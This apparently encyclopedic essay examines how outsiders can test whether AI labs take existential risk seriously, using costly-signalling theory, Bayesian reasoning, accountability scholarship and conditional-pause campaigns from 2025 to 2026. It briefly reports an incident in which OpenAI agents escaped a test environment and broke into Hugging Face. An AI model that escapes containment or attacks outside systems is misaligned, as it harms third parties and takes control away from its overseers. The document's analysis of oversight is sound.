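# How outsiders can test whether an AI safety organisation takes existential risk seriously

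## What "taking existential risk seriously" means and what counts as evidence of it

AI safety organisations say that reducing catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence is a main reason they exist. Some are companies that build the technology, such as DeepMind (now part of Google), OpenAI, Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, which all started with safety as part of their stated purpose. Others are non-profits that research the risk, evaluators that test the companies' models, and funders that pay for the work. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's control over its future. Outsiders cannot see these organisations' motives, so donors, critics, campaigners and some employees have proposed tests to reveal them.

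Much of the pressure for such tests comes from people who are themselves worried about existential risk. In 2025, their complaint was that all four companies were started in the name of safety and then greatly increased the danger. Some of them guess that several organisations in the field only pretend to care about extinction. They cite promises they say the companies broke, and the money that staff and some grantmakers stand to make from faster progress. They also find it suspicious that researchers who enjoy machine learning so often conclude that more machine learning is the way to make AI safe.

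Safety researchers inside the companies, including some at Google DeepMind, reply that critics mistake a disagreement about facts for insincerity. People who all fear catastrophe still disagree about how likely it is, how it would happen, and whether anyone could get the whole industry to slow down. Someone who gets these questions wrong may do harm without having lied. There is also no agreed record of which strategies have worked, so critics often see failure in work that the researchers consider a success. The researchers add that people who only wanted enjoyable technical work could have found it in plenty of other places. They concede that suspicion of senior leaders is more reasonable, because leaders' incentives are messier and their public statements more guarded.

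### Sincerity, competence and strategy

The two sides are partly answering different questions. One question is whether the organisation is sincere, meaning that the people who run it believe what they say about the risk and want to reduce it. The others are whether it is competent to reduce the risk and whether its strategy is right. An organisation can do well on any one of these and badly on the others. Most of what critics cite as evidence of insincerity, such as an increase in the danger, bears on competence or strategy at least as much.

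The fact that a frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time) is racing its rivals tells an outsider very little about its motives. Its leaders may believe that somebody will build very powerful AI soon whatever they do, that they would be more careful than the rivals who would otherwise get there first, and that only a company at the front has much influence over laws and industry habits. If all three beliefs are true, staying in the race lowers the total risk. Each belief can be disputed. Every lab can think itself the careful one, and each new entrant makes the others hurry, so believing the race can't be stopped helps make it unstoppable. But a leader could still sincerely believe the argument, or repeat it without believing it.

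A lab that races reluctantly should act differently from one that races gladly on decisions that the argument "others would be worse" does not cover. That argument gives a lab no reason to oppose a law that would bind the others equally, or to refuse to stop if they all stop, and only a weak reason to skimp on protecting a dangerous model from theft.

Calling someone "sincere" about the risk doesn't tell us whether they want to slow AI down. A person can think the risk is real, put it at 10 or 15 per cent, and still want powerful AI sooner because it might cure diseases or lengthen the lives of people alive now. That person is being honest and may have every fact right, but disagrees with critics about values, particularly how much future people count compared with people alive now. A donor who gives money to prevent extinction would still want to know if an organisation held this view.

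For these reasons it helps to ask instead about seriousness, defined fairly narrowly as the degree to which the risk leads an organisation to change its decisions to its own disadvantage. Outsiders can apply this definition without knowing what people in the organisation believe, and those people may disagree. A company's safety staff may be sincere while its board thinks mainly about revenue, but the resulting decision is what affects outsiders.

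Taking existential risk seriously does not guarantee safety. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, AI policy researcher Miles Brundage considers the related question of how an organisation could demonstrate that it, or its AI system, is not a significant danger to third parties. A lab that takes existential risk seriously but has a bad plan would fail that test, while a lab that builds nothing powerful would pass it without having thought about extinction.

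Anyone who wants to change an organisation needs to know why it falls short on existential risk, because a better argument may persuade a lab with a mistaken strategy but will do nothing to a lab that never cared. Some people in the field doubt that the reasons are worth distinguishing, since outsiders should rely on the organisation a little less whether it is dishonest, incompetent or gives the risk too little weight. That is reasonable for someone deciding how far to trust a press release.

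### Being answerable to somebody

Accountability can also make an organisation behave well, whatever its motives. The political scientist Mark Bovens developed a strict definition of it while studying the institutions of the European Union. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), he defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

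Each part of Bovens's definition excludes something that commonly passes for accountability. Publishing documents is not enough, because no particular forum has to scrutinise them. Consultation is not enough either, because it happens before the decision and nobody has to justify anything afterwards. Bovens puts special weight on the possibility of consequences, which he thinks distinguishes being held to account from merely providing information. He allows the obligation to be informal or even self-imposed, as with a voluntary audit, and the forum to be a court, a parliament or a journalist. The forum doesn't have to impose the consequences itself; an ombudsman may only be able to expose a failure and leave parliament to act.

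By this standard, a lab that publishes a two-hundred-page safety report and answers no questions about it is transparent but unaccountable. A critic's open letter does not create a forum if the company can ignore it without consequence, but it may create a weak one if the company would lose staff or customers by ignoring it.

Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a quality people praise, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which somebody can call an official or organisation to account. AI companies can easily claim the virtue without being subject to the mechanism. The mechanism can also work on people who lack the virtue: a company that follows a safety rule only because a regulator would otherwise fine it is accountable but, on that evidence, not serious about existential risk. The public may still be content with that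 arrangement.

Accountability in Bovens's sense is awkward to apply to extinction because the actor answers to a forum after the fact, and after extinction no forum would be left. Bovens notes that the prospect of scrutiny also works in advance, by making people anticipate the questions, and for existential risk it can work only in this way. Outsiders therefore have to judge how an organisation behaves beforehand in smaller matters, and infer from that how it would behave when the risk is existential.

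### Warnings as marketing

Organisations' own statements are the most plentiful evidence and also the weakest. Economists use the term cheap talk for a statement that has the same consequences for the speaker whether or not it is true. A chief executive who says that AI might kill everyone will draw the same headlines and the same questions from investors whether or not he believes it, so his audience cannot tell from the statement alone whether he does.

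Many critics go further and argue that the warnings are advertising, because a product that might end the world must be very powerful and is therefore presumably a good investment. They add that talk of a distant catastrophe draws attention away from harms AI already does, and that the proposed remedy tends to be more AI research by the same companies.

Müller and Spielkamp make the financial version of the charge in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that campaigns on the social effects of automated systems. They argue that extinction is a convenient risk for a company to worry about because it threatens no business model. If AI stays under control, the company's profits are safe, and if it doesn't, profits no longer matter. They also argue that safety research lets the company look responsible while it escapes accountability for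 more immediate harms. A company can benefit from the focus on extinction even if its people sincerely fear it, so the argument does not show that they are insincere.

The usual reply is that more companies would use fear to sell AI if it worked. For years, the heads of the largest technology companies played down the danger instead. Asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta chose "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos of Amazon said in 2018 that the idea of an AI overlord was overhyped, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of human-level AI. Their companies still did very well out of the AI boom.

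The timing of the warnings is also odd for a sales pitch. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In September 2024, when he had far more to sell, he published an essay on the coming "Intelligence Age" that didn't mention extinction. If the warnings had helped him sell AI, he would have emphasised them more as the business grew.

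That pattern did not last. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* (June 2026) describes the two companies warning of danger while releasing more capable models and filing to go public. In the same week as the article, Anthropic released a model that it described as the most capable it had ever made publicly available. So the reply rebuts the broad charge that the whole industry uses talk of extinction to sell its products. It does not rebut the narrower charge that some companies could benefit from sounding worried, because they recruit researchers who care about the risk and deal with officials who have begun to worry about it.

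Distrust of warnings affects honest speakers too. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026) models two competing labs, each with a private system for detecting danger. Each lab must decide whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its rival the evidence. A lab that receives a warning has reason to suspect exaggeration, since frightening a competitor slows it down. The labs set too high a threshold for acting on risk because they fear losing their place in the race, and they fail to act together even when warnings are compelling. This result is theoretical and nobody has observed it in practice, but it suggests that an outsider's distrust of warnings may do real harm when a warning is true.

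Actions, like statements, can be poor evidence that an organisation takes existential risk seriously. Safetywashing, a term modelled on greenwashing, means presenting ordinary or commercially useful work as a contribution to safety. Suppose a company trains its chatbot to follow instructions more reliably because customers have complained, then reports the project as research on keeping AI under human control. The work might reduce the risk somewhat, but it cannot show that the company cares about extinction, because a company that didn't care would have done the same thing for the same customers. Outsiders can test work offered as proof of concern by asking what an indifferent organisation in the same position would have done.

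### Signals that cost something

The economist Michael Spence formalised this comparison in a setting with much lower stakes, the job market. An employer cannot tell productive applicants from unproductive ones when hiring, but applicants can acquire a visible credential, such as education. Spence asked when an employer can learn anything about applicants' productivity from that credential.

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, supposes that an unproductive worker is worth 1 to the employer and a productive worker 2. Reaching education level $y$ costs the unproductive worker $y$, in money and effort, and costs the productive worker only $y/2$. The employer believes that everyone with at least $y^*$ of education is productive, and pays 2 to those people and 1 to everybody else. The unproductive worker then compares a wage of 1 with no schooling to a wage of 2 minus the cost of schooling,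 and stays out of school if

$$1 > 2 - y^*, \quad \text{that is, if } y^* > 1.$$

The productive worker goes to school if

$$2 - \frac{y^*}{2} > 1, \quad \text{that is, if } y^* < 2.$$

Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the applicants perfectly, and the employer's belief turns out to be correct. In general terms, a signal separates the two types when the benefit of being taken for the better type is larger than the cost of the signal to that type and smaller than its cost to the other:

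$$\text{cost to the serious} < \text{benefit} < \text{cost to the unserious}.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reputation for seriousness is worth 60 million dollars to an AI lab, through easier hiring and gentler regulation. Each month's delay of a new model costs any lab 20 million in lost sales, but a serious lab values the extra month of testing at 10 million, so its net cost is 10 million. An indifferent lab would lose money by delaying more than three months to gain the reputation, while a serious lab would still benefit from any delay shorter than six, so a four-month delay would tell them apart.

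A costly signal can show that an organisation takes existential risk seriously only if it costs a serious organisation less than one that isn't serious. Spence calls this difference the critical assumption. If the cost is the same for both, either both will send the signal or neither will, so it carries no information, however high the cost. For example, a delay may cost a lab little because the lab is rich and well ahead of its rivals, and then the delay is only evidence that the lab can easily bear it.

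A test can also be too hard. In Spence's example, raising the education requirement from 1.1 to 1.9 makes productive workers worse off and changes nothing for the others, who were not going to school anyway. Above 2, nobody goes. Critics who accept only a very large sacrifice as proof of seriousness may be asking for something that no lab, serious or not, would find worth giving. They would then learn nothing from a lab's refusal.

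The employer in Spence's model can also correct his mistakes more easily than observers of AI labs can. He hires many people, later sees how productive they are, and revises his beliefs if the credential misled him. Observers have only a handful of frontier labs to learn from, and how seriously a lab takes existential risk may only become fully clear at a moment of extreme danger. They could therefore be wrong about what a serious lab looks like for a long time.

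Scholars of international relations took up the idea because governments also struggle to convince each other of their threats and promises. They had long recognised two ways to make a signal costly. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) expanded these to four by distinguishing when the sender bears the cost and whether that cost depends on keeping the promise. *Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied the four to AI. The examples in the table are invented.

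| Kind of cost | When the lab pays | Does keeping the promise change the cost? | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, the lab pays only if it breaks its word | A lab promises to release no model before outside testing, and lets customers cancel their contracts if it does |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | A lab builds an isolated test facility that it cannot use for products |
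| Installment costs | Later, in stages | No | A lab signs a ten-year contract, with no right to cancel, for inspectors in its data centres |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, the lab earns money back by keeping its word | A lab deposits a billion dollars with a trustee, who returns it if the lab publishes every test result it promised |

Real signals usually combine these kinds of cost. The building in the second row, for example, costs money to construct and more to run each year. Quek also warns that some installment costs are less binding than they look, because the sender can stop paying. An annual safety budget is one of these unless something else, such as a contract or a public promise, makes it painful to cut.

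Quek ran separate experiments on sunk costs, installment costs, tied hands and reducible costs, with a total of 1,707 American adults. Participants read that one country had threatened another with war over territory, and that the threat had cost it 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from costless to extremely costly. They then rated how likely the country was to carry out the threat. Reducible costs made the threat more believable at both the low and high levels, while the other three did so only at the high level. Participants were judging imaginary states, so the results are limited evidence about how people judge companies. The experiments also measured only what people believed, which may be wrong. If a modest refundable deposit impresses people as readily as the experiments suggest, it would be an attractive way for a lab to look serious cheaply.

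### How far one piece of evidence should move an observer

Real evidence rarely separates serious labs from indifferent ones as perfectly as Spence's condition does. For example, indifferent labs sometimes delay a model and serious ones sometimes don't. *Signaling*, a glossary entry on the forum LessWrong, allows for this by defining a signal more loosely, as an action that is less costly, or just more likely, if the claim behind it is true. The "more likely" part of the definition can be used in calculations.

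The tool is the likelihood ratio, which is how probable a piece of evidence is if the organisation is serious, divided by how probable it is if the organisation is not. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{serious})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{not serious})}.$$

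Suppose an observer initially sees a 50 per cent chance, or odds of one to one, that an organisation takes existential risk seriously. For simplicity, the observer treats seriousness as a yes-or-no question. The probabilities below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

| Observation | Probability if serious | Probability if not | Likelihood ratio | Belief moves from 50% to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
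| The lab warns that AI could cause extinction | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.19 | 54% |
| The lab delays a model at real cost, citing the risk | 0.30 | 0.05 | 6.0 | 86% |
| The lab makes no such delay | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 42% |

The warning is very weak evidence, because almost every lab of this sort would issue one. The delay is strong evidence that a lab takes the risk seriously, because indifferent labs hardly ever delay. Its absence is only weak evidence of indifference, since most serious labs in the example never delay either. Critics who treat a missing sacrifice as proof of bad faith are wrongly assuming that the absence of a delay, in the third row, is as informative as the delay in the second.

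These numbers are rough, and changing them changes the conclusion. If the observer decides that an indifferent lab would delay 15 times in a hundred instead of 5, perhaps because it fears a lawsuit, the likelihood ratio drops from 6 to 2 and the delay raises belief only to 67 per cent. The conclusion also depends on the observer's starting belief. With the original ratio, a sceptic who began at 10 per cent would end at 40, and an admirer who began at 90 would end at 98. They would still disagree about the lab, even though they agree on how strong the evidence is. The arithmetic is useful because it gives people a more specific question to argue about. Instead of debating whether a delay "proves" anything, they can debate how often an indifferent company would have done the same, and there is some history they can check.

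Pieces of evidence also overlap. A lab that has warned once will very probably warn again, whatever its motives, so a second warning adds almost nothing. Treating ten warnings as independent facts, and so multiplying the ratio for a warning by itself ten times, would wrongly raise belief from 50 to 85 per cent, almost as far as the costly delay did. A safety policy, a safety team and a safety conference overlap in the same way if they all came out of one decision to look respectable.

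Once critics say that a delay would convince them, an indifferent lab has a reason to arrange one, especially for a model that was already running late. If that raises the chance of a delay from an indifferent lab to 0.25, the likelihood ratio falls to 1.2 and a delay is about as informative as a warning. Conduct remains stronger evidence if it happened before anyone was checking or would require too much sacrifice to stage.

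Two further difficulties arise because AI itself may change what is at stake. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) studies how the United States might assure other countries that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them, and much of its reasoning fits companies by analogy. The first difficulty it describes is a power shift. A sacrifice that looks large today may be trivial beside what a country or company hopes to gain once it has the technology, so an ill-intentioned one can behave well now and break its word later. A lab that expects to control much of the world's economy would hardly notice the losses from a four-month delay.

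The other problem is type shift, where the sender changes after sending the signal. In Spence's model, a worker's productivity is fixed, but organisations replace their leaders, and leaders change their minds, perhaps most of all when great power comes within reach. A signal that was accurate about the people who sent it may therefore be no evidence about whoever is in charge five years later. Patell and Guest see more promise in costs that would still change the sender's incentives later. They also consider what they call foreclosure guarantees, which are actions that would make it difficult or impossible for the sender to do the feared thing.

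## Asking in public: risk estimates and promises to pause if others do

The simplest test is to ask a lab's leaders a question in public and see whether they answer. They can usually say what they like without consequence, so it helps to choose a question that is awkward to refuse, or one whose answer people can hold them to later.

### A page of probabilities

In 2023, people worried about extinction proposed that labs explain publicly why they are building artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most valuable work better than people. A lab that builds AGI despite thinking it could kill everyone presumably has a reason, and if the lab published it, others could dispute that reason.

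A narrower proposal is for the company to publish its leaders' views on the risk on a page of its website. In the proposer's sample, which uses made-up figures, the leaders of an imaginary lab put the chance that AI kills more than a billion people at about 10 per cent, and the chance that an AI from their own lab does so within five years at about 3 per cent. They give separate figures for an AI that takes over much of the world mostly by itself and for one that helps terrorists. The company would link to this page whenever it wrote "catastrophe" or "AI safety" elsewhere, so that readers knew whether it meant mass death or something milder.

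An optimistic page would also satisfy the request. If a lab's leaders put the chance at one in a million, critics would at least know what they disagreed about. The page therefore gives outsiders a number to compare with the lab's behaviour, though it doesn't directly separate serious labs from indifferent ones. For example, a 3 per cent chance of killing a billion people means 30 million expected deaths, and a company that published that estimate would have trouble defending a small safety budget.

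The sample page leaves out the number that matters most to the usual defence of racing, which is how high the risk would be if this lab stopped and the others carried on. Leaders who put the world's risk at 10 per cent with their lab in the race and 12 per cent without it are claiming that their lab lowers the risk by two percentage points, and outsiders could ask how they arrived at that difference. If they think the risk is 10 per cent either way, reducing it is not a reason for them to race.

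The main objection is that a lab would suffer if it alone published an honest risk estimate. If OpenAI published an estimate of 10 per cent while Meta went on calling such fears overblown, business customers might prefer Meta, and regulators might scrutinise OpenAI first. Labs could avoid this by publishing on the same day, although competition law might make that difficult.

Defenders of the page reply that chief executives already give such estimates in interviews without visible loss. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the chance of disaster at about 25 per cent, yet investors valued his company at close to a trillion dollars in 2026, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. If the defenders are right, a lab can't cite commercial harm as a reason not to publish a number, but publishing one doesn't show that the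 lab would sacrifice anything for safety.

The page would need to define the event, because people have described Amodei's figure differently. Some have repeated it as the chance that AI ends civilisation. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, gives it as the chance that AI goes "really, really badly", which could include disasters that most people survive.

### Would you stop if everyone else did?

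In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, made the labs' case against slowing down unilaterally. He argued that if Anthropic announced a slowdown, rivals who don't believe in the risk would be delighted, because they would have a better chance of winning and an easier time recruiting.

Campaigners ask chief executives to promise a conditional pause, in which they would stop developing more powerful models if every other major developer verifiably did the same. A lab that makes this promise gives up nothing while its rivals keep going, so it can't use competition as an excuse to refuse.

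Lab executives usually describe a situation that game theorists call an assurance game, in which each side would stop if it could be sure the other would too. Journalists often call it a prisoner's dilemma, as in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a true prisoner's dilemma, a conditional pause would be hard to sustain, because each lab does better by racing even when the other stops. The invented payoffs below are for one lab facing one rival.

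| Outcome | Payoff in a prisoner's dilemma | Payoff in an assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 3 | 3 |
| The lab races and its rival stops | 4 | 2 |
| The lab stops and its rival races | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |

Both kinds of lab race when their rivals race, so outsiders can't tell them apart by watching the present competition. They would behave differently only if the rival stopped, which is the case the campaigners are asking about. If a chief executive refuses to promise a conditional pause, that suggests the first column of payoffs is accurate.

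Even a lab in the assurance game needs some confidence before it stops. If it thinks its rival will stop with probability $p$, stopping earns it $3p$ on average and racing earns it $2p + (1-p)$, so it should stop only if

$$3p > 1 + p, \quad \text{that is, if } p > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Suppose it has four rivals, any one of them could spoil the pause by racing, and each decides independently. It would then have to be about 84 per cent sure that each would pause. This is why the executives talk so much about verification, and their concern is fair even when they have other reasons for raising it.

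Outsiders learn much less when a lab agrees to a conditional pause than when it refuses one. Suppose that pausing would cost a lab 10 billion dollars, but its leaders see only a 1 per cent chance that every rival will stop. The promise then has an expected cost of 100 million dollars, which is little for a company of that size. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown and that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, would never agree to one. Any chief executive who shares his view can promise to pause without expecting to have to do it.

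Still, the promises could be useful even if some of them were insincere, because each one makes it a little easier for the next lab to believe that a pause could happen. Campbell (2026) reports in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* that Michaël Trazzi, an organiser of the campaign group Stop the AI Race, argued that a pause would become enforceable once everyone had agreed to pause if the others did.

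### The campaign and the first answers

The campaigners began with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had refused to sign a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. He later said he had refused because only the signatories would have stopped and nobody would have monitored them, whereas a useful pause needed the whole world, including China. He also thought a long pause could make things worse, because chips would keep improving and after ten years a hobbyist might have the computing power of a present-day data centre. A promise to pause only model development does not address this last objection.

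According to Stop The AI Race (2026), campaigners asked Hassabis in September 2025 to commit publicly to stopping if every other lab did. The following January, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, somebody asked him whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined in. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* reports that he answered "I think so", which is a weaker commitment than promising that Google would pause. Amodei said at the same meeting that he would prefer a slower pace, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

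On 21 March 2026, the group marched to the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to put the same demand to Amodei, Sam Altman and Musk. When Trazzi announced the march, he noted that Anthropic had just removed an earlier pause commitment from its safety policy (*Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes*, 2026). Campbell reported "dozens" of protesters. A second march followed on 11 July. Trazzi expected about 200 people, and Sloan, who took part, put the crowd in the "low hundreds" (*Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, 2026). Sloan said he joined because the demand was clear and the companies could conceivably meet it.

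Between the two marches, Anthropic and OpenAI published statements about slowing down. In *When AI Builds Itself*, published on 4 June, Anthropic wrote that it expected to "slow down or temporarily pause" if its rivals close to the frontier did the same and systems existed to verify it. It also promised to help build those systems. Sloan thought this matched the spirit of the marchers' demand, but the organisers objected that expecting to do something is different from committing to do it.

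Four days later, Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, wrote that an international organisation should make it possible to slow frontier development when needed. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. They did not name any condition under which OpenAI would pause. The first of their three goals for the company was an automated AI researcher, and they expected that AI systems might do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028.

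Anthropic had given much the same development as the reason the world might need to pause frontier AI. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* identifies the trigger in Anthropic's proposal as recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds its own successors. Altman and Pachocki argued that researchers need AI's help to make enough progress on keeping AI under control. Anthropic was automating its research too, and said that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its systems.

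### What a conditional promise has to specify

Nobody can tell whether a lab has broken a conditional promise unless the lab has said what would start the pause, who must take part, who would check, and what would end it. A lab that leaves out any of these can say later that the conditions were never met.

| Statement | What starts the pause | Who must take part | Who checks | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
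| Stop The AI Race, March 2026 | Every other lab stops | Every lab in the world | Independent auditors | Not stated |
| Hassabis at Davos, January 2026 | Every company and country joins | Every company and country | Not stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Self-improving AI, once others also slow down | Developers at or near the frontier | Verification systems that do not yet exist | Not stated, but the pause is "temporary" |
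| Altman and Pachocki, June 2026 | "When needed" | Not stated | Not stated, but an international body would coordinate | Not stated, but safety work should keep pace |

The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the non-profit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies on safety, reached a similar view. It found that the companies' calls for restraint were conditional on several well-resourced developers, including American and Chinese ones, stopping together on the same verifiable terms. No company offered to pause first. None had defined what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. Scientific American asked Anthropic how its pause would work and got no reply.

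The campaigners' demand has gaps as well. If every lab in the world must stop, one small company can prevent the pause. Anthropic's wording avoids that problem, but someone would still have to decide which developers count as near the frontier. The campaigners also did not say what would end the pause, and a chief executive could reasonably hesitate to agree to a pause that might last for ever.

These gaps are forgivable in an early proposal, since nobody has yet built the means of verification, but they become harder to excuse with time. Anthropic said it would spend the following months working with governments, researchers and rivals on whether a coordinated slowdown was practical, so outsiders can later check whether it has filled any of these gaps.

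### "Pacing the Frontier" and the September essay

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Later that month, 1,134 people from the AI industry signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. Notebookcheck reports that the signatories included Amodei, Pachocki, the DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and stresses that they did not ask anyone to stop. OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the letter as companies.

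Experts told Fortune (2026) that labs wanted the government involved because no company could credibly slow down alone. Neutral rules could bind every lab at once and let outsiders verify that a slowdown was real. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* collects three objections from critics. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American labs held back. Others suspected large companies of seeking rules that would keep smaller competitors out. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, pointed out that some of the signatories run the companies and "could just stop".

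Sinofsky's objection is weaker than it sounds, because the signatories had already said that no company or country would slow down unilaterally. If they are right that stopping alone would achieve little, their failure to stop is poor evidence of bad faith. But signing required little sacrifice, and they could do useful things without waiting for the US government. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz distinguishes between preparing the option to slow down and using it. He says that before the Hugging Face incident he would have opposed a forced slowdown as premature, but would still have wanted every lab to move resources into safety work, which he thinks would benefit the labs themselves.

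A signature is also better evidence of the signer's views than of the company's. Meta's chief scientist signed, while its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told the *New York Times* that tightly controlling AI would mean "abandoning our values".

By September, some leaders had become more explicit. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model, less than a week before the article appeared. A reader could see the release as hypocrisy or as an example of the pressure Pachocki described.

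Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* appeared on 12 September. The news agency ANI reported that he proposed outside evaluators based inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for its rivals, and Altman said OpenAI would match it. This was more than either company had offered in June, because outsiders can see whether the evaluators arrive, but the commitment to slow down still depended on others.

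### Asking the staff

Chief executives have to consider investors and lawyers, so some people in the field would rather ask safety researchers. They distinguish researchers who say that AI is risky from those who say that everyone should stop, including their own employer, and that they work there only because others are racing anyway. Many researchers seem to hold something like the second view but say only the first in public. Advocates of speaking out report that elected officials notice what researchers leave unsaid and reasonably conclude that the experts have things under control.

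One sceptic inside a lab doubted that even 50 employees, out of thousands, would publicly call for everyone to stop. The advocates thought a dozen respected people at one company would be enough to make it easier for the others to speak out. *Pacing the Frontier* later attracted far more than 50 signatures, but for a milder request, so it doesn't settle who was right. A few signatories went further, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race", Axios reports.

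The sceptics' main worry is that safety researchers who speak out could lose influence. A researcher who embarrasses her employer may lose permission to speak to the media, and senior managers may start to see the whole safety team as troublemakers when the team needs them to listen. The sceptics think an internal memo or an argument in a company-wide chat could change as many minds at less risk. They also warn against reading much into a company's media rules, because press officers exist to protect its image and the people who decide how to test a dangerous model usually work in another part of the organisation.

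The advocates accept that large companies are incoherent, but suggest using this as a test. A researcher could politely mention on a podcast that she would prefer the world to stop. If the press office objected, she could go to senior managers and explain why her remark differs from an ordinary political opinion. Their decision would be better evidence about the company than the press office's objection. The advocates add that a researcher who stays silent to keep her influence may be helping to reassure the public about something she finds alarming.

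Some people who fear extinction talk to officials about a more respectable danger instead, such as terrorists using AI to make a weapon, or mention extinction in a tone that suggests embarrassment. Advocates of plain speaking think listeners notice the embarrassment and take the danger less seriously. They recommend that people find a claim they firmly believe, even a modest one, and state it without apology.

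Critics of this advice reply that a belief is not obvious to an audience just because the speaker holds it firmly. Some people who put the risk at 25 per cent still hesitate to say simply that the race should stop, because a badly designed stop could leave the world worse off. The two sides disagreed about SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Those who favour bluntness wanted a bill aimed openly at extinction, while others thought a stronger bill would have been even less likely to pass. A cautious public statement may therefore reflect political judgement more than a lack of concern.

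The Superintelligence Statement of October 2025 leaves less room for interpretation. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities, until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. The ban would apply to everyone, and the statement specifies what would end it, which most of the pause statements do not. The Future of Life Institute counts endorsing the statement as one of the indicators in its index.

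A yes-or-no test makes it easy to compare people, but it doesn't show why they say no. A lab leader might support a verified pause but think that public support is the wrong condition for ending a ban, or that "superintelligence" is too vague to put into law. Outsiders learn more from a refusal if they ask which part the person rejects and what wording they would sign.

Staff could also make conditional promises of their own. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal from May 2026, explores whether researchers, acting separately from their companies, might pledge to pause their work under agreed conditions. They could lose their jobs over such a pledge, so it would be stronger evidence than a signature on a letter to the government. It would also test whether they meant it when they said they kept working only because of the race.

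### Does public pressure work?

Wiblin argued in late 2026 that holding AI companies to account in public had achieved a remarkable amount for modest effort. He said that many people inside the companies want to do the right thing, and that the companies fear employees will decide they are working for the bad guys. That would make it harder to keep and recruit people the companies badly need. If he is right, a small march or a critical article can matter when employees agree with it, even if the public never hears of it.

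In its call for the March demonstration, Stop The AI Race recounted its September 2025 request to Hassabis and his later openness to a pause, and concluded that "public pressure works". The order of events fits that conclusion but is weak evidence for it. Hassabis was answering an interviewer's easy hypothetical, and might well have said the same if nobody had campaigned. His objections to the 2023 letter also implied that he would view a worldwide, monitored pause differently, so he may not have changed his mind.

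It is just as hard to say what moved the companies later in the year. The July march took place the same weekend that OpenAI's agents were attacking Hugging Face. Altman said the breach affected him "viscerally", and afterwards that the industry might have to pace development to give society time to adapt, according to Axios. AI's growing ability to do AI research would have alarmed some executives anyway. Campaigners may have helped by giving them a ready-made position to adopt when they became worried, but nobody has shown how much.

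The executives' statements changed more clearly than their companies' actions. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause alone while their leaders were becoming more open to a joint pause. A company could defend both changes by saying that only a joint pause would help. Outsiders would then expect it to support laws that made a joint pause easier.

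Wiblin's example of the gap is a draft federal law that Anthropic circulated privately. By his account, the government could halt the training of a model only if the Commerce Secretary personally approved a detailed case and took it to a single federal court in Washington. The government would have to show that the danger was imminent and no milder measure would work, and any order would expire after 45 days. The draft also seemed intended to stop states from halting dangerous models themselves, although an omission in its wording left them that power. Yet Amodei had written in September that recursive self-improvement "must be pursued very carefully, if at all".

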